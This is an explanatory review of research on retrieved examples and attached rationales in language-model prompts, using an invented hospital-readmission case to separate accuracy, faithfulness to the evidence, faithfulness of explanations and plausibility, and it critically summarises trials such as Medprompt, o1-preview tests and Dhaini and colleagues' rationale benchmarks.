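# Retrieved examples as explanations in a language model's prompt: their effect on accuracy and faithfulness

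## Retrieved examples, explanations and the two meanings of faithfulness

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words and writes text by choosing likely continuations. Large models can often perform a task they were not trained for if the prompt, the text they receive as input, contains a few worked examples of it. Researchers call this in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Early systems showed the model the same examples with every question. Later ones search a store of past cases for those that most resemble the question. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 22 papers on this practice.

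In *Case-Based Reasoning with Language Models for Classification of Logical Fallacies*, Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that similar labelled cases would make their system's classifications more accurate, and that showing those cases would give a view of the model's reasoning. Counting right answers can test the first hypothesis. The second is harder to check, because a list of similar cases printed beside a prediction looks like an explanation whether or not the cases influenced the prediction.

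### A prompt for one patient

The patients in this example are invented. A 71-year-old man with heart failure is about to leave hospital. He lives alone and has had two other stays this year, and the ward wants to predict whether he will be readmitted within 30 days. His record is the query, the new case the model has to predict. If the prompt contains only the query, the model has to rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. It may do well, since many medical texts link heart failure with repeat admissions.

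The hospital also has records of earlier patients and their outcomes. Adding some of these to the prompt is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a store of texts and adds what it finds to the prompt before the model answers. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which combined a model's parametric memory with an external memory that people can inspect and replace. The store usually holds passages that state facts, but here it holds past cases with known answers. The retrieved examples are the cases that the search selects for their similarity to the query.

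To measure similarity, a program first turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the query's embedding with each stored one by cosine similarity. Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, write the formula as follows, with *E* for the embedding, *q* for the query and *P<sub>i</sub>* for the *i*-th stored problem:

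$$\operatorname{sim}(q, P_i) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(P_i)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(P_i)\rVert}$$

The numerator is the dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists, so that only their direction counts. A score of 1 means they point the same way. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic short. If the query is (4, 3) and a stored patient, B, is (3, 4), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Patient A, at (12, 5), scores 0.97. Patient C, at (5, 12), scores 0.86, and Patient D, a young woman with a broken wrist at (0, 1), scores 0.60.

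The program ranks the cases by score and returns the top *k*, however poor the match. With *k* = 3 it returns A, B and C. Hatalis and colleagues instead keep every case above a set score. A cut-off of 0.9 would keep only A and B, and a very unusual patient might get no examples.

Which examples count as similar depends on the text that is embedded. Sourati and colleagues wanted to match arguments that commit the same fallacy, so in one version they added an outline of each argument's structure to its text, with letters replacing particulars such as a thunderstorm or unfinished homework. The similarity score could then reflect an argument's form as well as its topic. A hospital faces a comparable choice, for example between matching on diagnosis and matching on circumstances at home.

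Each example can also carry a rationale, a text that says why its answer is right. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, took rationales from human annotators, from the model under test and from a separate model, and in their main comparison each of these sources worked from the correct answer. So the rationale for Patient B is hindsight, an argument for an outcome already on file. With rationales added, the whole prompt is still short:

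> Predict whether the last patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and give your reasons.
>
> Patient A: man, 74, heart failure, one earlier stay, daughter at home. Reason: someone at home can notice early signs of trouble. Outcome: not readmitted.
>
> Patient B: woman, 68, heart failure, two earlier stays, lives alone. Reason: repeated stays, and nobody at home to notice a decline. Outcome: readmitted.
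>
> Patient C: man, 70, heart failure and kidney disease, three earlier stays. Reason: the kidney disease makes his fluid balance hard to control. Outcome: readmitted.
>
> New patient: man, 71, heart failure, two earlier stays, lives alone. Reason:

The rationale comes before the answer in the examples. Luo and colleagues describe this as the typical layout for chain-of-thought prompting, where the examples lead the model to write reasons before its own answer. The model's stated reasoning is whatever reasons it writes for its prediction, before or after giving it. Unlike the rationales, which come from the archive and concern other patients, the stated reasoning is about the current prediction, and it can be false.

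### When a similar case explains a prediction

People used past cases to support new decisions long before language models existed. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician who remembers a patient from two weeks earlier and reuses that patient's diagnosis and treatment. They specify that important symptoms, and not hair colour, must have prompted the memory. Case-based reasoning, in their sense, solves a new problem in a cycle of four steps: retrieve similar solved cases, reuse a solution with changes where the cases differ, revise the proposed solution by testing and repairing it, and retain the result for next time. For the man with heart failure, revising would mean checking after 30 days whether he came back, and retaining would mean adding his record to the archive. A prompt with retrieved examples covers only retrieval and reuse. Dodge (2022),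 in *Position*, makes the same observation about explanations that consist of similar cases.

The simplest predictor of this kind is k-nearest neighbours (kNN), a classifier that gives the query the commonest label among its *k* most similar examples. With *k* = 3, patients A, B and C vote, and the prediction is readmission by two to one. Take B out of the archive and D moves up into third place. Her wrist healed without another stay, so the vote goes two to one the other way. Nothing else enters the calculation. Anyone who has seen the three neighbours and the voting rule has seen the whole cause of the prediction, and that is why showing the neighbours explains it. (Why these three were nearest is a question about the embedding, which the neighbours do not answer.)

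In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease built a system on this property by running kNN and other transparent classifiers on the internal representations of a trained neural model. The examples fully explain a classifier's prediction if the system shows every example used. Showing fewer makes the explanation easier to read but less complete. Su and colleagues caution that the examples explain the decision of the classifier on top, and that the neural model underneath may decide differently, by a process the examples do not reveal.

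Dodge goes further, arguing that designers should not offer similar cases as explanations unless the classifier is kNN or something close to it. With other classifiers, the cases can contradict the prediction they accompany. In an earlier study of reoffending that he cites, this happened for 16% of the test data, where fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted label.

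A language model with retrieved examples falls somewhere between these situations. The three patients are in its input, so they can affect the output. We can't assume the same of training cases selected after a prediction has been made. But no rule requires the model to count the three patients. It can adapt an old solution to a new case, as the physician does and kNN cannot, but it can also ignore all three patients and answer from its training. Whether the retrieved examples caused the prediction therefore has to be tested for each model and task. Agreement between the model and kNN on the same examples would at most suggest that the examples caused it.

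### Accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the true outcome. Dhaini and colleagues likewise measure how useful rationales are by how much task performance changes when the prompt includes them. This measure doesn't show whether the reasons a model gives accurately describe how it made its prediction.

A prediction is faithful to the evidence if it depends on, and agrees with, the information supplied in the prompt. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a study of geographic questions, rightly separates this from correctness about the world, since the supplied information may be wrong. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) test faithfulness by asking the same question twice, once with a context that contains the answer and once with the key information missing. The model should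 answer from the context alone and otherwise abstain. If it answers correctly when the key information is missing, it has drawn on parametric knowledge, which they call leakage. Most of their 39 models answered too readily. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, answered 28% of the questions whose context was insufficient, and 57% with its step-by-step thinking mode on. Those figures include wrong guesses as well as leaked correct answers.

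This definition fits past patients less well than it fits passages. A passage can contain the answer itself, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but Patient B's record doesn't show what will happen to another patient. Two of the three patients came back and one did not, so either prediction agrees with part of the evidence. The faithfulness of retrieved examples therefore has to be judged mainly by dependence, meaning whether the prediction would change if the examples did.

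An explanation is faithful when it correctly reports what determined the model's prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. They argue that human judges cannot assess faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. They also want faithfulness measured in degrees, since any explanation simplifies.

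Plausibility varies with the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that an explanation with technical vocabulary may persuade a lay person even if a doctor would spot its flawed reasoning. It also cites studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the predictions were wrong.

The word "faithfulness" can be misleading in this literature when used without qualification. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses "contextual faithfulness" to refer to tests of the stated reasoning, although the term sounds like faithfulness to the evidence.

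Suppose the man with heart failure is readmitted within 30 days, as the model predicted. The model's stated reason was that he resembles Patient B, who also lived alone after two earlier stays and was soon back in hospital. A doctor would probably find that plausible. Then someone reruns the prompt with the outcomes of all three patients reversed, and the model still predicts readmission. The prediction was accurate, but it came from parametric knowledge and not from the recorded outcomes, so it was not faithful to the evidence. The explanation was not faithful either, because it relied on Patient B's outcome, which had no effect on the prediction.

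Deleting Patient B alone would prove little, because Patient C supports the same prediction and could keep it unchanged. Deleting all three patients shows whether the model needs the examples, but a model that doesn't need them might still use them when they are present. Reversing the outcomes or inserting a false answer makes the prompt conflict with what the model learned in training. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) applies the same logic to a model called ATLAS. If the context contains a false answer, "Milan", and the model answers "Milan", it has relied on the context.

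Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that answers from memory that the capital of Germany is Berlin, then finds a retrieved document that agrees and cites it. The citation is correct and looks the same as one from a model that had used the document. They therefore call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations did not meet this requirement.

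That figure may be too high because the original test had no control, as Khan and Bhuyan (2026) point out in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They copied four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case the answer correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker, but the citation moved from an article about Ledger to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, the citation followed the planted words for about 14% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set drawn from the web. The test detects citations that follow matching words, but the answer may still have been based on the genuine source, which stayed in the prompt throughout.

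Other combinations are also possible. Luo and colleagues report earlier work in which models favoured answers near the end of the prompt. If the model predicts readmission mainly because Patient C comes last, while its stated reasoning mentions only the man's age and his living alone, then the prediction depends on the evidence but the explanation misreports how. If the model had written that this patient will be readmitted because the last one on the list was, the explanation would have been faithful, but no doctor would have accepted it. If the archive had recorded the outcomes wrongly, a model that followed them and gave them as its reason would be faithful in both senses but wrong about the patient.

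### What each study design can measure

No single design covers all four properties. If changing the examples changes a trial's prediction score, then some predictions depended on the examples. An unchanged score doesn't rule this out, because changes in individual predictions may cancel out. Measures of explanation faithfulness also differ. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for example, checks whether stated reasons help to predict the model's behaviour.

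| Study design | Accuracy | Faithfulness to the evidence | Faithfulness of the explanation | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare retrieved, random and no examples | Yes | Partly, if the score changes | No | No |
| Add, withhold or swap rationales | Yes | Partly, if the score changes | No | No |
| Alter, reverse or remove the retrieved examples | Only against true outcomes | Yes | Only if the study also checks the stated reasoning | No |
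| Compare the model with kNN on the same examples | Yes | Weakly: agreement can have other causes | No | No |
| Supply poorly matched examples | Yes | Partly, if predictions follow the bad matches | No | No |
| Test the stated reasoning against the model's behaviour | No | Only if the test alters the examples | Yes, by degrees | No |
| Ask readers to rate the explanations | No | No | No | Yes |

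## Accuracy trials comparing retrieved, random and no examples

To test whether retrieved examples improve predictions, researchers run the same queries through the same model several times, changing only the examples in the prompt, and count the correct answers. Each version of the prompt is one arm of the trial. The meaning of a gain in accuracy depends on which arms the trial includes.

### Four prompts for the same patient

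In the no-example arm, the prompt for the man with heart failure contains only the instruction and his record. The random arm adds three patients chosen at random from the archive, who might include Patient D with her broken wrist. The fixed arm adds three instructive patients, whom a doctor picks once for use in every query. The retrieved arm adds patients A, B and C, whom the search finds.

Any three patients show the model the layout of a record and the form of the answer, "readmitted" or "not readmitted". If random examples beat none, the improvement probably comes from general information of this kind, because random patients reveal little about this particular man. Examples chosen by a doctor can teach the same things more reliably, because a doctor would include both outcomes, whereas three random patients may all have stayed well, leaving the prompt without a readmission.

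Only retrieval chooses examples for their similarity to the patient in question, so the accuracy gap between retrieved and random examples is the best measure of what similarity adds. The measure is imperfect because the two sets of examples can also differ in their outcomes. If all of a frail patient's nearest neighbours were readmitted, the retrieved examples show only readmissions, while random examples may show both outcomes.

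A trial that compares retrieved examples only with no examples cannot separate these effects. The hospital might see a gain in accuracy and pay for a search system without learning that using the same three example patients in every prompt would have worked as well.

Trials should also test several random sets of examples, because accuracy can vary between sets. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, an early large language model, five random sets of examples for classifying film reviews as favourable or not. Four sets gave accuracies between 93.9% and 95.8%, and the other gave 86.9%. If a trial used only that last set for comparison, almost any selection method would appear to improve accuracy.

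### Gains on GPT-3 and GPT-4

Liu and colleagues proposed choosing the examples by similarity. They compared this with the same number of randomly chosen examples, averaging the random results over five runs. They did not test the model without examples, so their results show only what choosing by similarity adds over choosing at random.

On IMDB, a set of film reviews, accuracy rose from 87.95% with three random examples to 91.99% with three retrieved ones. The random runs had a standard deviation of 2.74 points, so a lucky random set could come close to the retrieved score. The gain was larger on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where the share of exactly correct answers rose from 28.6% with 64 random examples to 41.6% with 64 retrieved ones.

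The 41.6% came from an embedding model with further training in comparing sentences. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, the same model raised the score from 59.2% to 62.4%, but the version without the extra training lowered it to 57.5%. On IMDB, the version without the extra training scored 1.8 points higher. Using the best embedding model's score for each dataset will therefore overestimate what a hospital would gain, because the hospital has to choose a model before seeing the results.

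Some of the Natural Questions gain came from examples that nearly contained the answer. One test question asked which garden was the model for the Mughal Gardens at Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence. The search found a past question asking almost the same thing, with the answer "The Persian style of architecture", so the example worked like a retrieved passage. GPT-3 answered correctly with this example but named the Shalimar gardens when given random ones.

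Another question was where the Dewey decimal system came from. The retrieved examples were questions about the origin of the formula for the area of a circle (Archimedes) and of the name Jack Russell (Reverend John Russell). Neither example mentions Dewey, but both show that the answer should be a person. GPT-3 named Melvil Dewey when given these examples and a library when given random ones.

Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the store from 1,000 to 70,000 questions. Accuracy with retrieved examples rose as the store grew, while accuracy with random examples barely changed. This is good evidence that close matches caused the improvement, since a larger store makes retrieval more likely to find a close match but doesn't make a random draw more likely to be one.

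A later system, Medprompt, shows how small the contribution of similarity can be once a prompt contains other aids. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, built it for GPT-4 and tested it on MedQA, which has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added one technique at a time. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* gives the score at each step:

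| Prompt | MedQA accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 81.7% | |
| Random examples | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| Random examples with written reasoning | 87.3% | +3.4 |
| Retrieved examples with written reasoning | 88.4% | +1.1 |
| The same, with a vote over five runs and shuffled options | 90.2% | +1.8 |

Choosing the examples by similarity accounts for 1.1 of the 8.5 points, a net gain of about 14 questions. If more than about 50 answers changed between right and wrong when retrieved examples replaced random ones, that gain would not be statistically significant on the standard test for paired results.

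Nori and colleagues point out that each technique's measured contribution also depends on the order in which the techniques are added. They swapped in similar examples only after adding written reasoning, which may already have provided some of the same benefit. Averaging each technique's contribution over every possible order would be fairer but would take many more runs. Their ablation (a comparison of the system with and without its parts) also has no arm that uses similar examples without written reasoning, which would be the closest match to Liu and colleagues' experiment.

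Another likely reason for the difference between 13 points and 1 is that exam questions have different answer options, so a past question whose answer is "C" doesn't make "C" more likely for the query. A similar question can therefore help only through its medical content, much of which GPT-4 had already learned.

The benefit can vary just as much within one trial. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang (2026) asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model by then, to write plausible wrong options for exam questions, and scored their overlap with the options human writers had chosen. They compared no examples, five random examples and five retrieved examples on six datasets. For MedQA, the scores were 7.8, 11.9 and 15.1, so random examples added 4.1 points and retrieving similar ones added another 3.2. For ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores were 12.0, 15.0 and 15.1.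 Retrieval also added less than half a point over random examples on two other science datasets. Writing wrong options is a different task from predicting an outcome, but the trial includes all three conditions, which many comparisons do not, and random examples accounted for nearly all the improvement in two of the six datasets.

### Similar cases often share the query's answer

When the answers are categories, a similar example can help more directly, because its label may be the correct one for the query. Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens in three datasets: film reviews with five grades of sentiment, online comments with many different emotions, and sexist posts of four types. On average, 30.9% of the examples found by plain retrieval had the same label as the query.

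Only 30.9% of the retrieved examples had the same label as the input. With five equally common grades of sentiment, a random review would match 20% of the time. The retrieved reviews matched about 29% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

A hospital has to make the same correction. If 15% of its patients return within 30 days, two random patients will share an outcome 74.5% of the time (0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85), mostly because neither returned. If nearest neighbours shared an outcome 75% of the time, the search would add almost nothing. The hospital can compare these two rates in its own archive before it involves a language model.

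Gao and colleagues then tried to raise the match rate. They first ran the model without examples to find its two most likely labels, then kept only the similar cases that had one of those labels. For the comment "Ok! I like making friends", the two labels were love and joy. Plain retrieval found four comments about friends, only one of which was labelled love or joy, and the larger model answered "joy". With examples limited to those two labels, it correctly answered "love".

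They also tested stricter versions that kept only cases the model had previously got wrong. Across all versions, 44.2% of the examples had the same label as the query. The table shows average macro F1 scores with four examples for the two sizes of Flan-PaLM 2. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. The fixed arm had one hand-picked example per label.

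| Examples in the prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 52.7 |
| Fixed, one per label | 45.2 | 53.1 |
| Plain retrieval | 45.6 | 54.6 |
| Gao and colleagues' strictest selection | 49.8 | 56.2 |

Plain retrieval raised the larger model's accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered the smaller model's by 1.2. Even on the larger model, the fixed examples beat retrieved ones on film reviews, 56.5 to 55.4. The comparison did not include random examples.

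Gao and colleagues attribute their method's success to the higher match rate. Models tend to predict the labels of examples that resemble the query (the copying effect), so more correct labels should mean more correct predictions. This is probably part of the explanation, but their figures show that it can't be all of it. For the sexist posts, plain retrieval matched the query's label 42.6% of the time, yet the smaller model scored 48.5 with those examples and 50.7 with none. Moving from the simplest version of their selection to the strictest lowered the match rate slightly, from 49.5% to 48.3%, but raised the score from 49.3 to 53.9. Examples the model had previously got wrong seem to have helped it distinguish between two labels in a way that a correct label alone did not.

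The better examples were also less similar to the query. Gao and colleagues had to go past 250th place in the similarity ranking for these posts to find four that met the strictest conditions. They acknowledge a weakness in the method. If the right label is not among the two labels the model rates most likely, every example in the prompt has a label that is wrong for the query.

### How many examples to show

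Adding examples raises the chance that the prompt includes a useful one, but each additional retrieved example is less similar to the input than the one before. In Gao and colleagues' data, the match rate for film reviews fell from 29.6% with four retrieved examples to 28.6% with eight. Average scores hardly changed: 54.6 with either number on the larger model, and 45.6 against 45.4 on the smaller one. When the number of examples doubled, the smaller model's score fell by 1.4 points for the sexist posts and rose by 1.6 for film reviews.

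On Natural Questions, where an additional example may contain the missing fact, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3 improved as they increased the number of examples from 5 to 64. On IMDB, they stopped at three because more did not help. Medprompt gained 0.4 points when its designers raised the number of examples from 5 to 20 and the number of votes from 5 to 11, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

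These results suggest that no single number of examples is best in general. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which models kept improving with thousands of examples. It also cites OpenAI's advice that too much retrieved text can make its o1 models less accurate.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make o1-preview reason at length before it answers. Medprompt had elicited such reasoning from GPT-4 partly by showing it worked examples. Examples help less if a model reasons without them and has already learned the format of exam questions.

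Nori and colleagues tested o1-preview with no examples, five random examples and five retrieved examples, averaging three runs of each. The changes below, reported by Microsoft, are in percentage points relative to the prompt without examples.

| Benchmark | No examples | Five random | Five retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | 95.6% | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 94.6% | −1.1 | −0.1 |
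| MedMCQA, Indian entrance exams | 81.4% | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| MedQA | 94.9% | −1.4 | −2.2 |
| US licensing exam, sample questions | 94.0% | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| US licensing exam, self-assessment | 91.8% | −1.0 | −0.6 |

The clearest reversal was on MedQA, where random examples raised GPT-4's score by 2.2 points but lowered o1-preview's by 1.4. Retrieved examples lowered o1-preview's score further. Nori and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may no longer be an effective way to steer reasoning models.

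The table as a whole supports a weaker conclusion. Microsoft reports that retrieved examples lowered the average from 94.2% to 93.7%, but those averages match the table only if MedMCQA, where retrieved examples helped, is left out. Over all six benchmarks, the mean change is −0.2 points for retrieved examples and about −0.5 for random ones. MedMCQA is also a much larger test, with 4,183 questions, so its gain of 1.2 points means about 50 more right answers, compared with about 28 fewer on MedQA. The Japanese exam has only 275 questions, and its gains are three questions or fewer. Retrieved examples did at least slightly better than random ones on four of the six benchmarks, so similarity may still have helped a little, even where adding examples lowered accuracy.

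A ceiling on scores doesn't fully explain why the examples didn't improve accuracy. Some MedQA questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys, which limits any model's score, but o1-preview still had room to improve, since a majority vote over 15 runs raised its accuracy on every benchmark by between 0.6 and 2.0 points.

It is less clear why the examples lowered o1-preview's accuracy on MedQA. Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model, but they could not check because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning. Their examples also appear to have given answers without the written reasoning included in Medprompt's examples, so the comparison with GPT-4 is uneven.

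Examples can also lower the accuracy of models other than reasoning models. *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR conference, tested Medprompt's components on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples gave the best MedQA score, 64.03%, ahead of every version with examples, retrieved or not. Together with the results for the smaller Flan-PaLM 2, this suggests that examples can fail to help weak models, which may be unable to use them, as well as strong models, which may not need them.

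o1-preview dates from September 2024, and the evidence on GPT-5, a later model, is much weaker. Perry and Li, in *Leveraging Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Enhanced Comment Feedback Prediction with Large Language Models*, report that GPT-5 classified online comments as positive, constructive or negative with 82.4% accuracy from a plain prompt and 89.5% with four retrieved examples. A more carefully worded prompt without retrieval reached 88.7%, so retrieval's advantage over a good prompt was 0.8 points, not 7.1. Their main comparison has no random arm, and the work is an unreviewed preprint that names Claude and Gemini as competitors without saying which versions. It is weak evidence that retrieved examples help GPT-5, and no evidence that their similarity does.

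In the 2026 workshop study *Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?*, McConomy, Bond and colleagues tested different instructions for using the same past experience. They gave GPT-4o, Grok and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 the same library of 87 risk patterns, which are general descriptions of how AI projects go wrong, and had each model pick the ten that best applied to a new project. In one arm the models chose freely, and in another they had to check each pattern's conditions against quoted evidence from the project.

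With this structure, Grok found 83% of the five patterns an expert had chosen beforehand, compared with 53% without it. GPT-4o went from 50% to 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek R1 found 55% when choosing freely but gave no usable answer in any of its 30 structured runs, because its long reasoning reached the output limit first.

Every arm contained the full library, so the study can't show whether past experience helps, only that instructions for using it may suit one model and not another. Even that is tentative, because the study has only ten cases, all from real estate, and the one expert was the lead author. McConomy and colleagues ran each case three times and treated the 30 results as separate observations, which makes the gain for Grok look more certain than ten cases justify.

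## Trials that attach explanations to the examples

Patient B's record already shows that she came back to hospital. Her rationale adds a claim that she came back because she had repeated stays and nobody at home to notice a decline. The rationale could improve predictions by showing the model which details matter. But models also tend to imitate the format of the examples, so rationales in the prompt lead the model to write its own reasons before it answers, and that alone can raise accuracy. If a gain comes from the model's own writing, the hospital could get it by asking the model to think step by step, without anyone writing rationales for the archive.

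### Early results with GPT-3 and its successors

Early studies disagreed about how much explanations help. *Can Language Models Learn from Explanations in Context?* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found gains in large models. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) reported small to moderate gains for OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and larger ones for text-davinci-002, a newer OpenAI model.

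One of their tests listed made-up facts about eight people and asked, for example, who hangs out with a student. The explanation for the answer, Mary, was that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle. Another test added misleading paragraphs to questions. The last was e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Ye and Durrett put the rationale either before or after each example's answer, and the model wrote its own reasons in the same position. A model that gives its answer first can't have used the reasons it writes afterwards, so any change in accuracy must come from reading the rationales in the prompt. With the rationale first, the model's own writing can help too. These are the accuracies for text-davinci-002:

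| Test | No rationales | Rationale after the answer | Rationale before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts | 72.0% | 81.1% | 86.9% |
| Questions with misleading paragraphs | 77.7% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| e-SNLI | 69.1% | 69.4% | 75.6% |

Reading the rationales raised the model's accuracy by 9 points on the questions about made-up facts, which share a simple two-step form. On the other two tests, reading them made almost no difference, and accuracy rose by 5 or 6 points only when the model wrote its reasons before answering. The gain on e-SNLI is uncertain because accuracy in that condition had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across three sets of examples.

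For the three older models, "small to moderate gains" describes the better of the two layouts. Putting the rationale first raised accuracy in four of nine comparisons and lowered it in five. InstructGPT fell from 56.8% to 41.8% on e-SNLI. Ye and Durrett point out that the large gains in earlier work came from program-like tasks such as adding integers, while theirs required reasoning about a text. (They also found the models' own explanations unreliable, even on the made-up facts.)

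Writing rationales by hand is slow. In *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023) automated the task with a method called AMPLIFY. A small model, GPT-2, gives each word of an example a score, called a feature attribution, for how much it contributes to predicting the correct label. AMPLIFY then creates the rationale by putting the five highest-scoring words into a fixed sentence that describes them as important clues to the answer.

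In one test question, a machine short-circuits when a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time, and the red wire is never supposed to touch it. The model has to decide whether a typical person would say that the red wire caused the short circuit. GPT-3.5 overlooked the rule about the red wire when the prompt had ordinary examples or human-written reasoning. It identified the rule and answered correctly when the examples included keyword rationales.

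Over seven tasks, AMPLIFY raised GPT-3's average accuracy from 56.8% to 67.2% and GPT-3.5's from 60.8% to 72.7%. But it also changed which examples the prompt contained. Krishna and colleagues took questions that the large model had got wrong and ranked them by how confidently GPT-2 got them wrong (the probability it gave the wrong label minus the probability it gave the right one). When they picked examples without using this score, accuracy with the keyword rationales was 59.3% for GPT-3 and 62.0% for GPT-3.5, only 2.5 and 1.2 points higher than without rationales.

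The remaining 7.9 and 10.7 points therefore depended on the choice of examples. Krishna and colleagues did not test the chosen examples without keywords, so it is unclear how much the keywords contributed. Gao and colleagues' results with previously failed examples suggest that the choice alone can matter.

### Six benchmarks and four models

Dhaini and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B, all from 2024 or earlier, with six examples per prompt. The benchmarks were e-SNLI, ECQA (common-sense questions), SNARKS (identifying which of two similar sentences is sarcastic), Boolean expressions such as "not (True) and (True)", causal judgment (stories like the one about the red wire) and GSM8K (school math problems).

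Only ECQA and e-SNLI had human rationales. GPT-4o-mini and the small reasoning model o3-mini each wrote a set of rationales for every benchmark. Each tested model also wrote its own rationales in numbered steps, a method from *Self-AMPLIFY* (2024). The table gives accuracy with randomly selected examples, averaged over the four tested models and five runs.

| Benchmark | No examples | No examples, step by step | Examples without rationales | Model's own rationales | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
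|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 76.0% | 75.6% | 79.1% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| e-SNLI | 59.3% | 59.1% | 72.4% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| SNARKS | 56.6% | 75.2% | 58.7% | 55.6% | – | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Boolean expressions | 51.6% | 80.6% | 67.1% | 87.7% | – | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| Causal judgment | 58.7% | 64.8% | 61.9% | 65.0% | – | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| GSM8K | 24.6% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 69.0% | – | 76.8% | 76.5% |
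| Average | 54.5% | 72.7% | 68.6% | 70.6% | – | 77.0% | 75.6% |

With the best rationales, accuracy rose by 22.7 points on SNARKS and 24.5 on Boolean expressions. On ECQA it rose by 0.8 points, or two or three questions, and on e-SNLI by 0.2, or less than one question. These figures slightly overstate the gains because they use whichever source of rationales scored highest on each benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's rationales had the best overall average, but they lowered accuracy on e-SNLI by 2.3 points.

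Dhaini and colleagues suggest that human rationales may still have an advantage on tasks like e-SNLI, which require fine distinctions of meaning. A simpler possible explanation is that, for e-SNLI alone, they told GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini not to reveal or hint at the answer in the rationale. On SNARKS, o3-mini could write that option (a) was sarcastic and explain why. The e-SNLI comparison is therefore partly between human rationales that explain the answer and model rationales that had to avoid it. Length doesn't account for the difference, since the human rationales averaged 11 words and the models' ran to between 49 and 77.

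They also conclude that smaller models gain more from rationales, but their results with randomly selected examples don't show this clearly. GPT-4o-mini's rationales raised the average accuracy of Llama-70B by 10.6 points, Llama-8B by 10.3, and Mistral-7B, the smallest model, by 6.4.

A hospital would probably have a model write the rationales, since few archives record why each patient did or did not return, and someone would need to check them. *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, includes examples with machine-written reasoning. Three annotators reviewed 450 of these examples and found that the reasoning reached the correct answer in 82.2% of them. Giving the model the recorded outcome, as Dhaini and colleagues did, keeps it from producing a rationale for the wrong outcome, but the reasons it gives can still be wrong.

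### Reading reasons or writing them

A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave no examples scored 75.2% on SNARKS and 80.6% on Boolean expressions, far above six examples without rationales. On GSM8K it scored 80.9%, higher than every prompt with rationales. On ECQA and e-SNLI, both step-by-step reasoning and rationales made little or no difference. Rationales helped most on tasks where writing out the steps also helped, so much of their effect may come from getting the model to write.

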